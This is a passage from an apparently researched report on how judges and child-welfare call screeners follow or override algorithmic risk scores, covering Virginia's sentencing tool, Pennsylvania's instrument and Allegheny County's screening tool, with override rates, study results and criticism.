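These tests can't detect every aim a judge might have. For example, she might treat two defendants of the same age, facing the same charge, differently because of who depends on them at home. Angelova and colleagues accept that such a judge might not be mispredicting risk, but they argue that she would still be doing worse than the algorithm at the task the law gives her.

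### Arrests are not the same as crimes

More than four-fifths of the released defendants counted as committing misconduct had been arrested again. An arrest depends on where police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on what the person did. If police arrest some people more readily than others for the same behavior, those people build up longer records and are more likely to be arrested next time. A tool that relies on past arrests would then predict new ones well, and a judge who discounted a record that reflected heavy policing would seem to be making mistakes.

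Missed court dates are a useful check because they depend much less on the police than arrests do. By that measure, most judges still did worse than the algorithm, but only 20 percent did worse than a lottery. Judges did much worse when measured by violent arrests, which probably leave police less discretion than minor ones. So the problem with arrest data weakens the comparison with a lottery, but it does not overturn the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm.

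### How much depends on the extrapolation

Without the random assignment of judges, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Their estimate of 90 percent assumes that the pattern across judges continues beyond the data. When they more cautiously extended the pattern only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases for everyone else, the share was 87 to 90 percent.

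The comparison with a lottery is much less reliable. If 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct when released, and 15.9 percent of those released did, then only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have. But the rate was about 21 percent among released defendants with the same mix of recommendations as the detained. Either judges detained unusually safe people, which is hard to believe, or the 14.7 percent is too low. If the detained defendants' true rate was 21 percent, the rate for all defendants would be about 16.7 percent, and the average judge would have done slightly better than a lottery.

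A rough check with the paper's own counts gives more support to the comparison with the algorithm. The tool recommended release for 84.5 percent of defendants, close to the 83 percent who were released. Among those released in line with its advice, about 14 percent committed misconduct. The tool's overall rate would have been as high as the judges' 15.9 percent only if about 27 percent of the people judges detained against its advice would have committed misconduct when released. Those people were probably somewhat riskier, since they averaged 13 prior arrests compared with 7, but they would have had to be almost twice as likely to commit misconduct as the people judges released on the same recommendation.

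## Do sentencing judges follow the scores?

Virginia's judges followed the state's tool in a little under half of the cases where it recommended a milder sentence. The scores changed sentences, but incarceration did not fall because judges became harsher toward high scorers as well as more lenient toward low scorers. In Pennsylvania, an interview study found that judges mostly ignored the state's tool.

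### Who gets a score in Virginia

The NVRA began as a way to save prison space. In 1994, Virginia abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, the state turned to risk assessment to avert a fiscal "collapse" of its prison system. Locking up fewer nonviolent offenders would make room for violent ones serving longer terms. The legislature told the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to build the tool. *Using risk assessment to inform sentencing decisions for nonviolent offenders in Virginia* describes the aim as diverting 25 percent of nonviolent, prison-bound offenders to other sanctions.

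The 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac explains how the tool works. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the commission introduced a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002. An offender should get a score only if he meets all of these conditions:

- His conviction is for a drug offense, larceny or fraud.
- He has no current or past conviction for a violent crime.
- The state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison for him.
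- He did not sell a large quantity of cocaine, and his offense carries no mandatory term behind bars.

A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for the type of offense and the offender's criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. The commission based the tool on the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and designed it to predict a new felony conviction within three years of return to the community. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 points for five or more past terms of adult incarceration.

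The commission chose a cut-off meant to pick out the lowest-risk quarter. A press article, *Sentencing by the Numbers*, puts the cut-off at 35 points and describes a test on people who had left prison five years earlier. Of those who scored 35 or less, 12 percent had committed new crimes, versus more than 38 percent of those who scored higher. The commission raised the cut-off by 3 points in July 2004.

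The tool seems to separate offenders less well than those figures suggest. Stevenson and Doleac report in the *Online Appendix* (2023) to their published article that the tool gave the higher score to the reconvicted offender in 58 percent of random pairings of an offender who was later reconvicted with one who was not. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. Their own, much more complex model reached only 59 percent, probably because reoffending is hard to predict within such a narrow group, so the checklist itself is probably not the problem.

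If an offender scores below the cut-off, the judge's cover sheet has a ticked box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Where the guidelines call for more than 12 months, the alternative can be probation or a shorter jail term. Where they call for 12 months or less, it means probation or another sentence without jail.

A judge in Virginia can ignore the box without explaining why. The state's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who departs from them must give reasons in writing, and about 80 percent of sentences comply. A ticked box adds the alternative to the sentences that count as compliant and leaves the original range in place, so either choice complies. Kentucky's bail judges had to give at least a brief reason to override their default, but in Virginia jail or prison was in effect still the default.

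### The jump at the cut-off

To find out whether judges used the tool, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just above and just below the cut-off. This comparison would be unreliable if officials had adjusted scores to get the result they wanted, but the researchers found no sudden change at the cut-off in offenders' ages, records, offenses or recommended sentences.

According to the 2019 working paper, offenders just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The published article's appendix reports a similar difference in sentence length, about 1.75 months on an average of 10.7. The margin of error is about 1.6 months, so the true difference could be quite small or nearly twice the estimate.

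The low-risk label and the recommendation change together at the cut-off, so the jump measures their combined effect. The jump may also reflect prosecutors' decisions. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the score is available during plea negotiations, so a prosecutor may offer a defendant with a low score better terms before the judge is involved.

In the working paper, judges followed the recommendation for an alternative sentence in 44 percent of cases. The 6-point jump suggests that many of these offenders would have received one without the recommendation. But the two figures are not fully comparable, because a shortened jail term counts both as following the recommendation and as incarceration.

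Only about 70 percent of offenders who appeared eligible for a score had one, partly because Stevenson and Doleac's definition of eligibility was slightly too broad. Commission staff told them that officials were less likely to complete the assessment when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence.

### Why incarceration did not fall

A tool that only recommends milder sentences should reduce incarceration if judges respond to it. Stevenson and Doleac tested for this effect using about 64,700 felony cases from the two years before and the two years after July 2002, with offenders who were not eligible for the NVRA as the control group.

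The appendix shows that the chance of jail or prison rose by 1 percentage point among eligible offenders relative to the control group. That rise could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than about 1 point. Sentences became about 4 percent longer, which could also be due to chance.

Judges seem to have held the lack of a recommendation against offenders. Formally, an unticked box left the guidelines sentence unchanged, but *Sentencing by the Numbers* describes a score above 35 as a recommendation of jail time, and some judges may have read it that way too. The jump at the cut-off could mean that judges treated low scorers more leniently, high scorers more harshly, or both. Since total incarceration did not fall, both probably happened.

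The working paper supports this interpretation. No scores exist from before July 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac estimated them from age, offense and criminal history. After the tool arrived, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of eligible offenders with the lowest estimated scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The appendix reports another measure of this shift. Judges already gave longer sentences to riskier offenders before 2002, and this relationship became about 24 to 29 percent steeper afterwards, depending on the measure of sentence length.

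There is no sign that crime fell, although holding riskier people for longer could have reduced it even with the same number behind bars. The share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. When the three years were counted from release, the rise was 1.6 points and statistically significant. New felony charges did not fall either. The published article's abstract reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

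Using the jump at the cut-off, Stevenson and Doleac estimate in the working paper that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This is evidence against the explanation that time behind bars made high scorers more likely to reoffend and so canceled the benefit of holding them. The tool's weak predictions are a more likely explanation, along with judges' reluctance to act on one of its main inputs, the offender's age.

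### The same pattern in reverse for rape

Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders in July 2001, which can only make sentencing recommendations harsher. Higher scores raise the top of the guidelines range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and a low score leaves the range unchanged.

The working paper finds that sex offenders just above the first cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34 percent longer. But the overall incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points after Virginia adopted the tool, and their sentences became about 24 percent shorter. Judges must have become more lenient toward low scorers, although the tool never recommended leniency. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) also reports shorter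 sentences for rape, but longer ones for sexual assault. Virginia had started using the score to calculate the guidelines sentence itself for sexual assault, which may explain part of the difference.

Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them a second opinion to cite if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime. This resembles Albright's argument that a recommendation can reduce the blame for a bad release. It might also explain why the tool lowered sentences for rape but not for drug and property crimes. Leniency toward a rapist is more likely to cause a public outcry, so a judge has more use for protection from blame.

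### Leniency toward young offenders

A young offender can score as high risk with a fairly short record because his age adds so many points. Stevenson and Doleac report in their appendix, however, that judges gave offenders under 23 sentences about 25 percent shorter than those of older offenders with the same score. The gap was still about 23 percent when they compared offenders with the same recommended sentence and allowed for differences between judges.

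Suppose a 21-year-old and a 45-year-old both score 40. The younger man got 13 of his points for his age, so the older man must have got more points elsewhere, probably for his record. A judge who sentences on the record alone will give the younger man less time, even though the tool rates them equally risky.

Sentencing law has long treated youth as a reason for leniency, on the view that immature and impulsive people are less to blame for what they do. The same immaturity makes them more likely to reoffend. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), which summarizes Stevenson and Slobogin's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, describes a hypothetical judge who learns that a young woman is "high risk" but knows little about how the tool scored her. If her age produced much of the score, the judge may punish her more for her youth,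 which would otherwise have been a reason for some leniency. Virginia's judges can find the scoring details in the worksheets behind the cover sheet.

The tool still led to somewhat harsher sentencing of young offenders. Relative to older offenders, their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points after 2002, and their sentences became about 12 percent longer. At about the same time, Virginia made juvenile records easier for prosecutors and probation officers to obtain, which could have hurt young offenders especially. But that change also applied to young offenders who were not eligible for the NVRA, so the comparison with them should largely remove its effect.

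If young people deserve less punishment, a judge who is lenient with a young defendant despite a high risk score is not making a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have counted such choices as prediction errors, and so exaggerated how badly judges predict. They expect judges' reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too. However, that reluctance cannot explain the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm within every age group the researchers checked.

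Some leniency based on age is harder to defend. Campbell (2023), in *Happy Birthday, Go to Jail*, found that Pennsylvania offenders sentenced just after their 20th birthday were 3.5 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those sentenced just before it. Campbell attributes the jump to the change in the first digit of the offender's age. A birthday doesn't make an offender more blameworthy, and the date of sentencing is weak evidence of how mature he was when he committed the crime. But this bias mainly affects people close to a birthday, so it cannot account for most of the gap between Virginia's offenders under 23 and older offenders.

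The tool's age groups do not match the legal tradition of leniency toward young defendants very well. The tool gives a 29-year-old the same 13 points as a 19-year-old, but the tradition does not extend to people in their late twenties.

### If judges had followed every recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac simulated strict adherence to the tool. According to the published article's abstract, there would have been less incarceration but longer sentences for the young. The size of both effects depends on what adherence means, especially for high scorers, who get no recommendation from the tool beyond the ordinary guidelines. The appendix tests four versions:

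| Simulated rule | Change in incarceration among eligible offenders | Change for offenders under 23 relative to older ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Low scorers serve no time | −19 points | +12 points |
| 2. Low scorers serve no time, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines call for prison | −7 points | +8 points |
| 3. As in 2, and high scorers get the average sentence for their score and guidelines sentence | +5 points | +11 points |
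| 4. Low scorers serve no time, and high scorers get the average sentence | −7 points | +16 points |
| What judges actually did | +1 point | +4 points |

The increase under rule 3 probably comes from using averages. If some high scorers get probation and others get two years in prison, their average sentence is well above zero. Giving all of them that average would jail people who in reality got probation.

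All four rules would have been worse for young offenders, relative to older ones, than what judges did, but not all of them would have sent more young people to jail. About 27 percent of eligible offenders were under 23, so rule 1 implies that incarceration would have fallen by about 23 percentage points among older offenders and 10 points among the young. Under rule 4, it would have fallen by about 12 points among older offenders and risen by about 4 points among the young. The additional people in jail would have been young high scorers whom judges had not sent to jail.

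Under rule 1, judges free every low scorer but sentence high scorers as they actually did, including any leniency for youth. Virginia could therefore have come much closer to the legislature's aim without making judges treat young people as the scores suggest. The working paper makes the conflict between that aim and leniency for youth look sharper because its only estimate for the young, a relative increase of 15 points in incarceration and 53 percent in sentence length, is close to the result under rule 4.

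The study's 2019 abstract presents as its main puzzle that reoffending did not fall. It also discusses race at length, reporting no statewide change in racial disparities. The 2024 abstract gives more weight to judges' other aims and to how much incarceration would have fallen if judges had strictly followed the scores.

### Fourteen years after the launch

Virginia's judges followed the recommendation about as often in 2016 as in the tool's early years. In *Judging Risk*, the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan report that 46 percent of eligible offenders scored as low risk that year and that judges gave 42 percent of those offenders the recommended alternative sentence. That is about 19 percent of all eligible offenders.

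Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 paper reports that judges' use of the scores appeared to decline over time, and suggests that judges did not find them useful. The abstract of the 2024 article does not mention a decline. The agreement rate barely changed, from 44 to 42 percent, but the scores' influence could still have fallen.

The commission had also revised the tool by 2016. It removed employment and marital status in 2013, so the 42 percent may cover a different mix of offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision affected incarceration or reoffending. The evidence that use declined is therefore weaker in Virginia than in Kentucky, where researchers could measure the fall in the release rate.

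Garrett and Monahan found wide variation between judicial circuits as well as between individual judges. In their survey of Virginia's judges, a strong majority agreed that judges should consider the risk of reoffending when sentencing eligible offenders, but a sizable minority were very uncomfortable with the goals and use of risk assessment. One judge paid very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics".

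Some judges were not fully aware that risk assessment was available, and the state had given them almost no training in it. Training might change their decisions, but it would probably have little effect on judges who had read the score and disagreed with it.

### Too few places to send people

A strong majority of the judges surveyed also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. A judge may agree that a drug user is low risk and still hesitate to put him on probation if the nearest treatment program is full or far away. In a separate study, Garrett and colleagues found evidence that judges were more likely to divert low-risk offenders in counties with alternatives such as mental health treatment (cited in Stevenson and Doleac's working paper). *Risk and Resources*, based on 24 interviews about the NVRA, also lists the availability of local programs among the influences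 on how judges use the tool.

A shortage of treatment places probably explains some departures from the recommendation, but the evidence does not show how many. Counties that pay for treatment may also have more lenient judges and prosecutors, who would divert more people even without the programs. Judges can follow the recommendation without a treatment place by ordering ordinary probation or, when the guidelines sentence is prison, a shorter jail term. A shortage also cannot explain why judges are lenient toward young defendants with high scores, many of whom would need the same programs.

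### Pennsylvania's judges and their instrument

Pennsylvania's courts began using a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. It evaluates "the relative risk that an offender will reoffend and be a threat to society", according to official wording quoted in Pruss's *Algorithmic Fairness in Practice*. Reoffending here means a conviction for a new offense, according to The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*. The state spent a decade developing the instrument and held several public hearings. According to *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025), it is meant to help judges identify which cases need further evaluation and possibly intervention. It gives judges less to follow than the NVRA does, because it suggests only that they find out more about an offender, not what sentence to impose.

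For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other officials in the state and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument. Pruss attributes this to the organizations around the judges rather than to distrust of algorithms, which researchers often use to explain such behavior. Counties have their own norms about presentence investigation reports, which describe an offender's background. The state's sentencing commission had also changed the instrument after years of opposition, and information about the instrument did not reach judges effectively.

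Judges could easily ignore such an instrument because of local practice, without having any opinion about algorithms. In a county where judges already order a report in most serious cases, advice to seek more information changes little. Where reports are rare, perhaps because the county has few staff to write them, the advice may be impractical.

Pruss's evidence comes from what officials said, so it cannot rule out that the scores had some influence on sentences. In Virginia, a judge compared risk assessment to consulting psychics, yet sentences across the state still jumped at the cut-off. A similar effect seems less likely in Pennsylvania, where the instrument recommends no particular sentence, but only a study of actual sentences could detect it.

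## How often do call screeners in Allegheny County follow the score?

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, followed the AFST's automatic recommendation to investigate in 61 percent of cases during the tool's first two full years. Their decisions matched the scores more closely after the county introduced the tool in August 2016, mainly for families with the highest scores, but the 61 percent figure does not measure that change.

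The AFST has a default decision for its highest scores and, since late 2018, for its lowest ones, so staff who disagree have to override the default. Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument has no such defaults.

### From the phone call to the decision

State officials sort each report of maltreatment into one of two legal categories. Reports of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, are Child Protective Services (CPS) reports, and the county must investigate them whatever the score. Reports of a risk of harm, for example from neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, are General Protective Services (GPS) reports, which the county may investigate or close. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), 79 percent of the county's reports in 2017 were GPS reports. The agreement rates cover only GPS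 reports, because staff have no choice about whether to investigate CPS reports.

The evidence in a GPS report can conflict. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a researcher describes sitting beside a social worker who was deciding whether to investigate a young couple. A relative had called to say that the house was filthy and that both parents were using cocaine and had left their one-year-old son unsupervised in the middle of the day. Medical and criminal records showed that the parents had a history of drug problems. But a worker who visited found the house clean. The mother had been sober for a year and was at home full-time, and the father had a job, though he said he was using drugs again.

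A GPS report goes through five steps:

1. The screener takes down the allegations and the names of the children and adults involved.
2. She looks these people up in the child-welfare case system, in court and jail databases, and in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services.
3. She rates the level of risk and the threat to the child's safety, each from 1 to 3.
4. She runs the AFST with a click and sees the result.
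5. She recommends screening the report in or out, and her supervisor makes the final decision.

For some families, including the couple's, a worker visits the home before the final decision. Since 2016 the county has required this visit, called a field screen, when a child in the household is under 4. Before that, the age limit was 7.

Screeners used to differ a good deal in how often they searched a family's records. Before the county introduced the tool, some told Hornby Zeller Associates, the consulting firm that evaluated its introduction, that they checked the Data Warehouse for nearly every report, while others did so less than half the time (*Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation*, 2018). A search usually took 10 to 15 minutes, but could take hours for a family with a long history. The AFST draws on the same records automatically, so a score can alert a screener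 to a history she has not read, but may add little if she has already read it.

Once a supervisor screens a report in, a different worker investigates. The county does not show the score to investigators or caseworkers, so the score can affect whether an investigation takes place but should not directly affect the findings.

### What the score predicts

The AFST predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. The developers built the first model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, choosing from about 800 pieces of administrative data, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2024 summary of research on the tool. The model gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score in the household.

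Removal is a court's response to danger, not a direct measure of harm. The county chose it partly because a judge decides, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency. But a removal can happen only if someone reports the family and the agency acts on the report. Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with a state office that represents parents, told the ABA Journal that such tools are a feedback loop in which a biased system predicts its own behavior.

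The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The screener saw the higher of the two scores. The county dropped this second prediction in late 2018 because it had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect, and because staff often felt that reports with high scores on it did not need an investigation.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the developers also removed records of public benefits and most behavioral-health records in the 2018 revision, because these no longer matched the historical data or were unstable over time. They kept child-welfare, jail and juvenile-probation records, and added birth records and the current allegations. They also replaced the original regression with LASSO, a method that keeps only the most useful predictors.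 When a child whom a court later removed from home was randomly paired with a child who stayed at home, the first version gave the removed child the higher score 70 percent of the time, and the second version did so 76 percent of the time.

The developers originally left the current allegations out of the tool because screeners could judge those themselves. Screeners asked for them to be included, and the county agreed because this gave screeners more confidence in the score. The change may also have raised the agreement rate without changing any decisions, because the tool now uses information that screeners were already using.

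### When the computer preselects the decision

The county has changed its defaults along with the model:

| | August 2016 to November 2018 | Second version, from late 2018 | As described in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default is to screen in | Removal score of 18–20 | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 at home |
| Default is to screen out | None | Score of 1–10 and all children aged 12 or over | Score of 1–12 and all children aged 7 or over |

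The county calls the current defaults the high-risk and low-risk protocols. When one of them applies, the screener sees its name instead of a number, and the case system preselects the matching decision. For all other reports, the screener sees a score from 1 to 20 with no default.

By 2024 the low-risk protocol covered more scores and younger children than in 2018. For a family with a score of 12 and an 8-year-old, the 2018 rules set no default, but under the later rules the default was not to investigate.

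The first version had a flag called a "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could always override it. The flag depended only on the removal score, so a screener could see a 19 with no flag if the 19 came from the prediction of another report.

Unlike Kentucky's release default, the high-risk default favors intervention. It also takes more work to override, because the supervisor has to justify the override in writing.

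### What the 61 percent covers

The most cited agreement rate is for the first version of the tool. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff screened in 61 percent of the reports that the tool flagged for automatic investigation. The rate was 63 percent in the first full year, so there is no sign that staff followed the flag more often as they got used to the tool.

The department's figures for the same two years show how often staff screened in reports at each level:

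| Result shown to the screener | Screened in |
|---|---|
| Automatic screen-in flag | 61% |
| High score | 47% |
| Medium score | 42% |
| Low score | 31% |
| No score | 23% |
| All GPS reports | 41% |

Staff investigated flagged reports about twice as often as low-scoring ones, but they still closed almost four in ten flagged reports without an investigation and investigated 31 percent of low-scoring ones. Low scores had no default decision until the end of the period, so the 31 percent is not an override rate. As of April 2017, about a tenth of reports got no score because the county had only basic facts, such as age and address, about everyone involved.

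Other figures for disagreement appear to conflict with the 61 percent. A 2018 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, which the department cites, found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the flags, rather than 39 percent. The paper came out before the two-year period ended, so it covers an earlier stretch of the tool's use. Carnegie Mellon researchers found that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), but that figure covers all scores, not just the flags. Under the first version, a score of 12 came with no recommendation, so whether a decision disagreed with it depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

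In 2024 the department wrote that supervisors "regularly" override the defaults in the newer protocols, but it gave no rate for either protocol. The 61 percent figure applies to a model and a flag that the county replaced in 2018. Agreement may be higher now, because the high-risk protocol leaves out households where every child is 16 or 17, and staff often doubted that reports about older children needed an investigation.

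### Why 61 percent does not measure influence

To measure the flag's influence, researchers need to know what share of the flagged reports staff would have investigated without it. They have to estimate that share from other periods because the county never withheld scores at random. The county says it decided against a randomized trial mainly for practical reasons.

Staff screened in 45.5 percent of all GPS reports in a comparable year before the tool. If they would have screened in flagged reports at only that average rate without the flag, then the flag raised the rate for those reports by 15 or 16 percentage points. The real increase was probably smaller, because families with long histories of abuse reports, jail or foster care would have attracted attention without a score.

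The developers' own research suggests that staff were already investigating most such cases. In the years before the tool, they had screened in about 75 percent of the children whom the model would have flagged. The rate with the flag was lower, at 61 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of children and the second is a share of reports. The earlier data also come partly from years before a change in state law brought in many more reports, and the county investigated a smaller share of reports as their number grew. The difference therefore cannot show that the flag made staff less likely to investigate, though it illustrates how much an estimate of the flag's influence depends on the baseline.

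The overall screen-in rate is no better as a measure. It was 41.4 percent under the first version of the tool, about 4 points lower than in the earlier comparison year. A Stanford University evaluation found that the rate had been falling before the launch and largely stopped falling afterward. The tool may have prevented a further decline, or the rate may have been about to level off anyway.

Staff could also judge a report before they saw its score. In late 2017, when the hotline was short of staff and calls were increasing, screeners began sorting reports into piles by how serious they seemed. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile received high-risk scores when someone ran the AFST, sometimes a week or two later. Department managers discovered this partly by luck and then began monitoring how long each step took.

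### How far decisions moved

A better comparison uses the same scale before and after the launch. Researchers can calculate the score each old report would have received and see how often staff investigated reports with that score. According to the department, a 2023 analysis of this kind by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan found that staff became less likely to investigate the lowest-risk reports and more likely to investigate the highest-risk ones. The analysis compared January 2013 to June 2016 with July 2019 to December 2020, so other changes in those years could explain part of the difference.

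Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that decisions shifted toward the scores in 2016 and 2017, soon after the launch. Other events had less time to affect that comparison. The researchers also studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and found that staff did not follow those scores blindly.

Stanford's second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 20,000 reported in the 17 months after the county fully introduced the LASSO model, from October 2019 to March 2021. After adjustment for differences between the groups, children in the later group were about 2 percentage points more likely to be screened in. Nearly all of the rise came from a substantial increase among children under the high-risk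 protocol.

A 2-point rise overall can mean a large change for the families affected. If the protocol covered a fifth of the children (a hypothetical figure) and nothing changed for the rest, the rise among the covered children would be 10 points.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other policy changes or the COVID-19 pandemic. When the county introduced the tool, it also changed its rules on home visits and gave screeners a larger role. Before 2016, screeners mainly collected information for their supervisors. Afterward they also recommended a decision, which could have changed the results even without a score.

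In 2019, the department judged that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model, though it gave no figures. The low-risk default was only a few months old at the time. The department considered a stronger approach for very high and very low scores.

Later research suggests a larger role for the high-risk default. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) mainly studies racial gaps and finds that they narrowed. The narrowing was concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default usually applies. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the development of the AFST, so they have a stake in how well it performs, although the article was peer-reviewed.

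Even so, these results do not separate the effect of the default from the effect of the prediction, which Albright tried to do in Kentucky. The reports with the default also have the highest scores, and staff might have acted on an 18 without the default. A regression discontinuity between scores of 17 and 18 would help, because only the 18 can trigger the high-risk protocol.

### Why staff override the flag

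The department attributes many overrides to the children's ages. The model often flags teenagers whose families have long histories with the agency, but staff may not see abuse or neglect in the new report. Hospital records suggest that high-scoring children face serious dangers. Children with a removal score of 20 were about 21 times as likely as those with a score of 1 to go to hospital for a self-inflicted injury or suicide attempt, though the rates were only 0.65 and 0.03 percent.

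A supervisor can accept that such a teenager is at risk but override the score if investigating the parents seems the wrong response. The department suggested finding these young people support outside the child-welfare system. Such overrides resemble the leniency of Virginia's judges toward young offenders.

Screeners also had doubts about the scores. Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed them in early 2017, a few months after the launch, and 18 of the 21 then on staff replied. Half were confident that the tool could accurately assess risk. When asked how often a score seemed inaccurate, 72 percent answered "occasionally" and another 11 percent said more often. Some objected that the tool could not take account of a family's current circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

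Only 7 of the 18 call screeners in the survey said that they always or almost always used the tool to inform their recommendation, while 6 used it occasionally and 5 almost never or never. Three of those who did not use it explained that they had already formed a recommendation before running the score. With so few people, each answer counts for almost 6 percentage points. The survey also left out the supervisors, who make the final decisions.

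A screener can think a score is occasionally wrong and still follow most scores. A tool that ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly will rank many families wrongly, so it would be more worrying if a screener never noticed a doubtful score. The survey is better evidence of how screeners felt about the tool than of how often they departed from its scores.

In a later interview study by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, which the department summarizes, screeners did not know which data the AFST used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different information to see what changed the score. In the 2017 survey, by contrast, 89 percent of respondents had said they understood the data sources. A screener may know that jail records count without knowing how much an arrest adds to the score.

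Some screeners in Kawakami's study felt pressure to follow the tool or did not want to do the extra work of disagreeing with it, so some of the agreement may come from the effort an override takes. The screeners also used the details of the allegations to piece together an account of what was happening in the family, and used that account to decide whether to rely on the score.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports similar reasoning in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' recorded discussions. The workers paid attention to extremely high or low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they seldom changed the decision, and attributed the conflict to the algorithm's reliance on old data or its lack of context. They did not seem to object to algorithms on principle. If Allegheny's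 staff reason the same way, they would notice the scores that carry a default even without the default.

### Critics, the county and the Justice Department

Critics and the county draw different conclusions from the overrides. Kath Xu, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), asked whether a tool that had cost over a million dollars was worth the money if screeners disagreed with it and investigations continued at a high rate. Erin Dalton, director of the Department of Human Services, told the Associated Press that staff could always override the tool. She dismissed as "hypothetical" a simulation in which the tool decided alone, and argued that workers should not have to make about 15,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information.

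A tool that staff often override can still be useful, because it may have changed their other decisions. The right to override protects a family only if a supervisor recognizes that the score is misleading, which is difficult when staff don't know how the tool weighs its inputs.

The county does not tell families their scores. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, recalled a judge who demanded to know one family's score. The county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Dalton opposes giving parents their scores because she worries it could discourage them from seeking help. Officials in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool, said in 2022 that they would share the score with families who asked.

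The ACLU and the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group also criticized the tool's design. According to the MacArthur Foundation's summary, they argued that technical choices had become policy decisions, that people could look risky because of their associates, that the tool collected too much data, and that families had no way to amend old records. Their concern about behavioral-health records, which often reveal a disability, became the center of a federal complaint.

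The Associated Press (2023) reported that Frank had complained to the US Justice Department in October 2022 on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability. By then, the department's civil-rights lawyers were examining whether the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. Frank later said the lawyers had opened a formal investigation in February 2023, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. The department declined to comment on it. A county spokesman had said the county was not aware of any complaints to the department, Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* reported.

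In one of Frank's cases, Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities, lost custody of their seven-month-old daughter after taking her to hospital for dehydration. Frank says a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county says caseworkers never see the AFST score. If Frank's account is accurate, the caseworker either learned the score in some other way or meant a different assessment.

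In response to the disability criticism, Putnam-Hornstein said she knew of no child-welfare risk assessment, computerized or manual, that leaves out parents' mental health and substance use. She also described the AFST as "advisory only". Her first point is a reason to examine the other assessments too, but it does not answer whether an agency may legally count a disability against a parent.

The Justice Department's inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an investigation by an advocacy newsletter strongly critical of such tools. The newsletter also describes a new $6 million federal program to help states, territories and tribes try out predictive analytics in child welfare, including at hotline intake. Allegheny County still uses the AFST and says on its website that the tool supports professional judgment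 rather than replacing it (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*).

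## Do call screeners notice when the score is wrong?

Allegheny County's screeners probably did not recognize wrong scores as mistakes, but they often made up for them. A technical fault gave them miscalculated scores without their knowledge for much of the tool's first two and a half years. They still investigated most of the high-risk families whose scores were too low, apparently because they relied on the call and the family's records. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high.

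### A fault in the county's software

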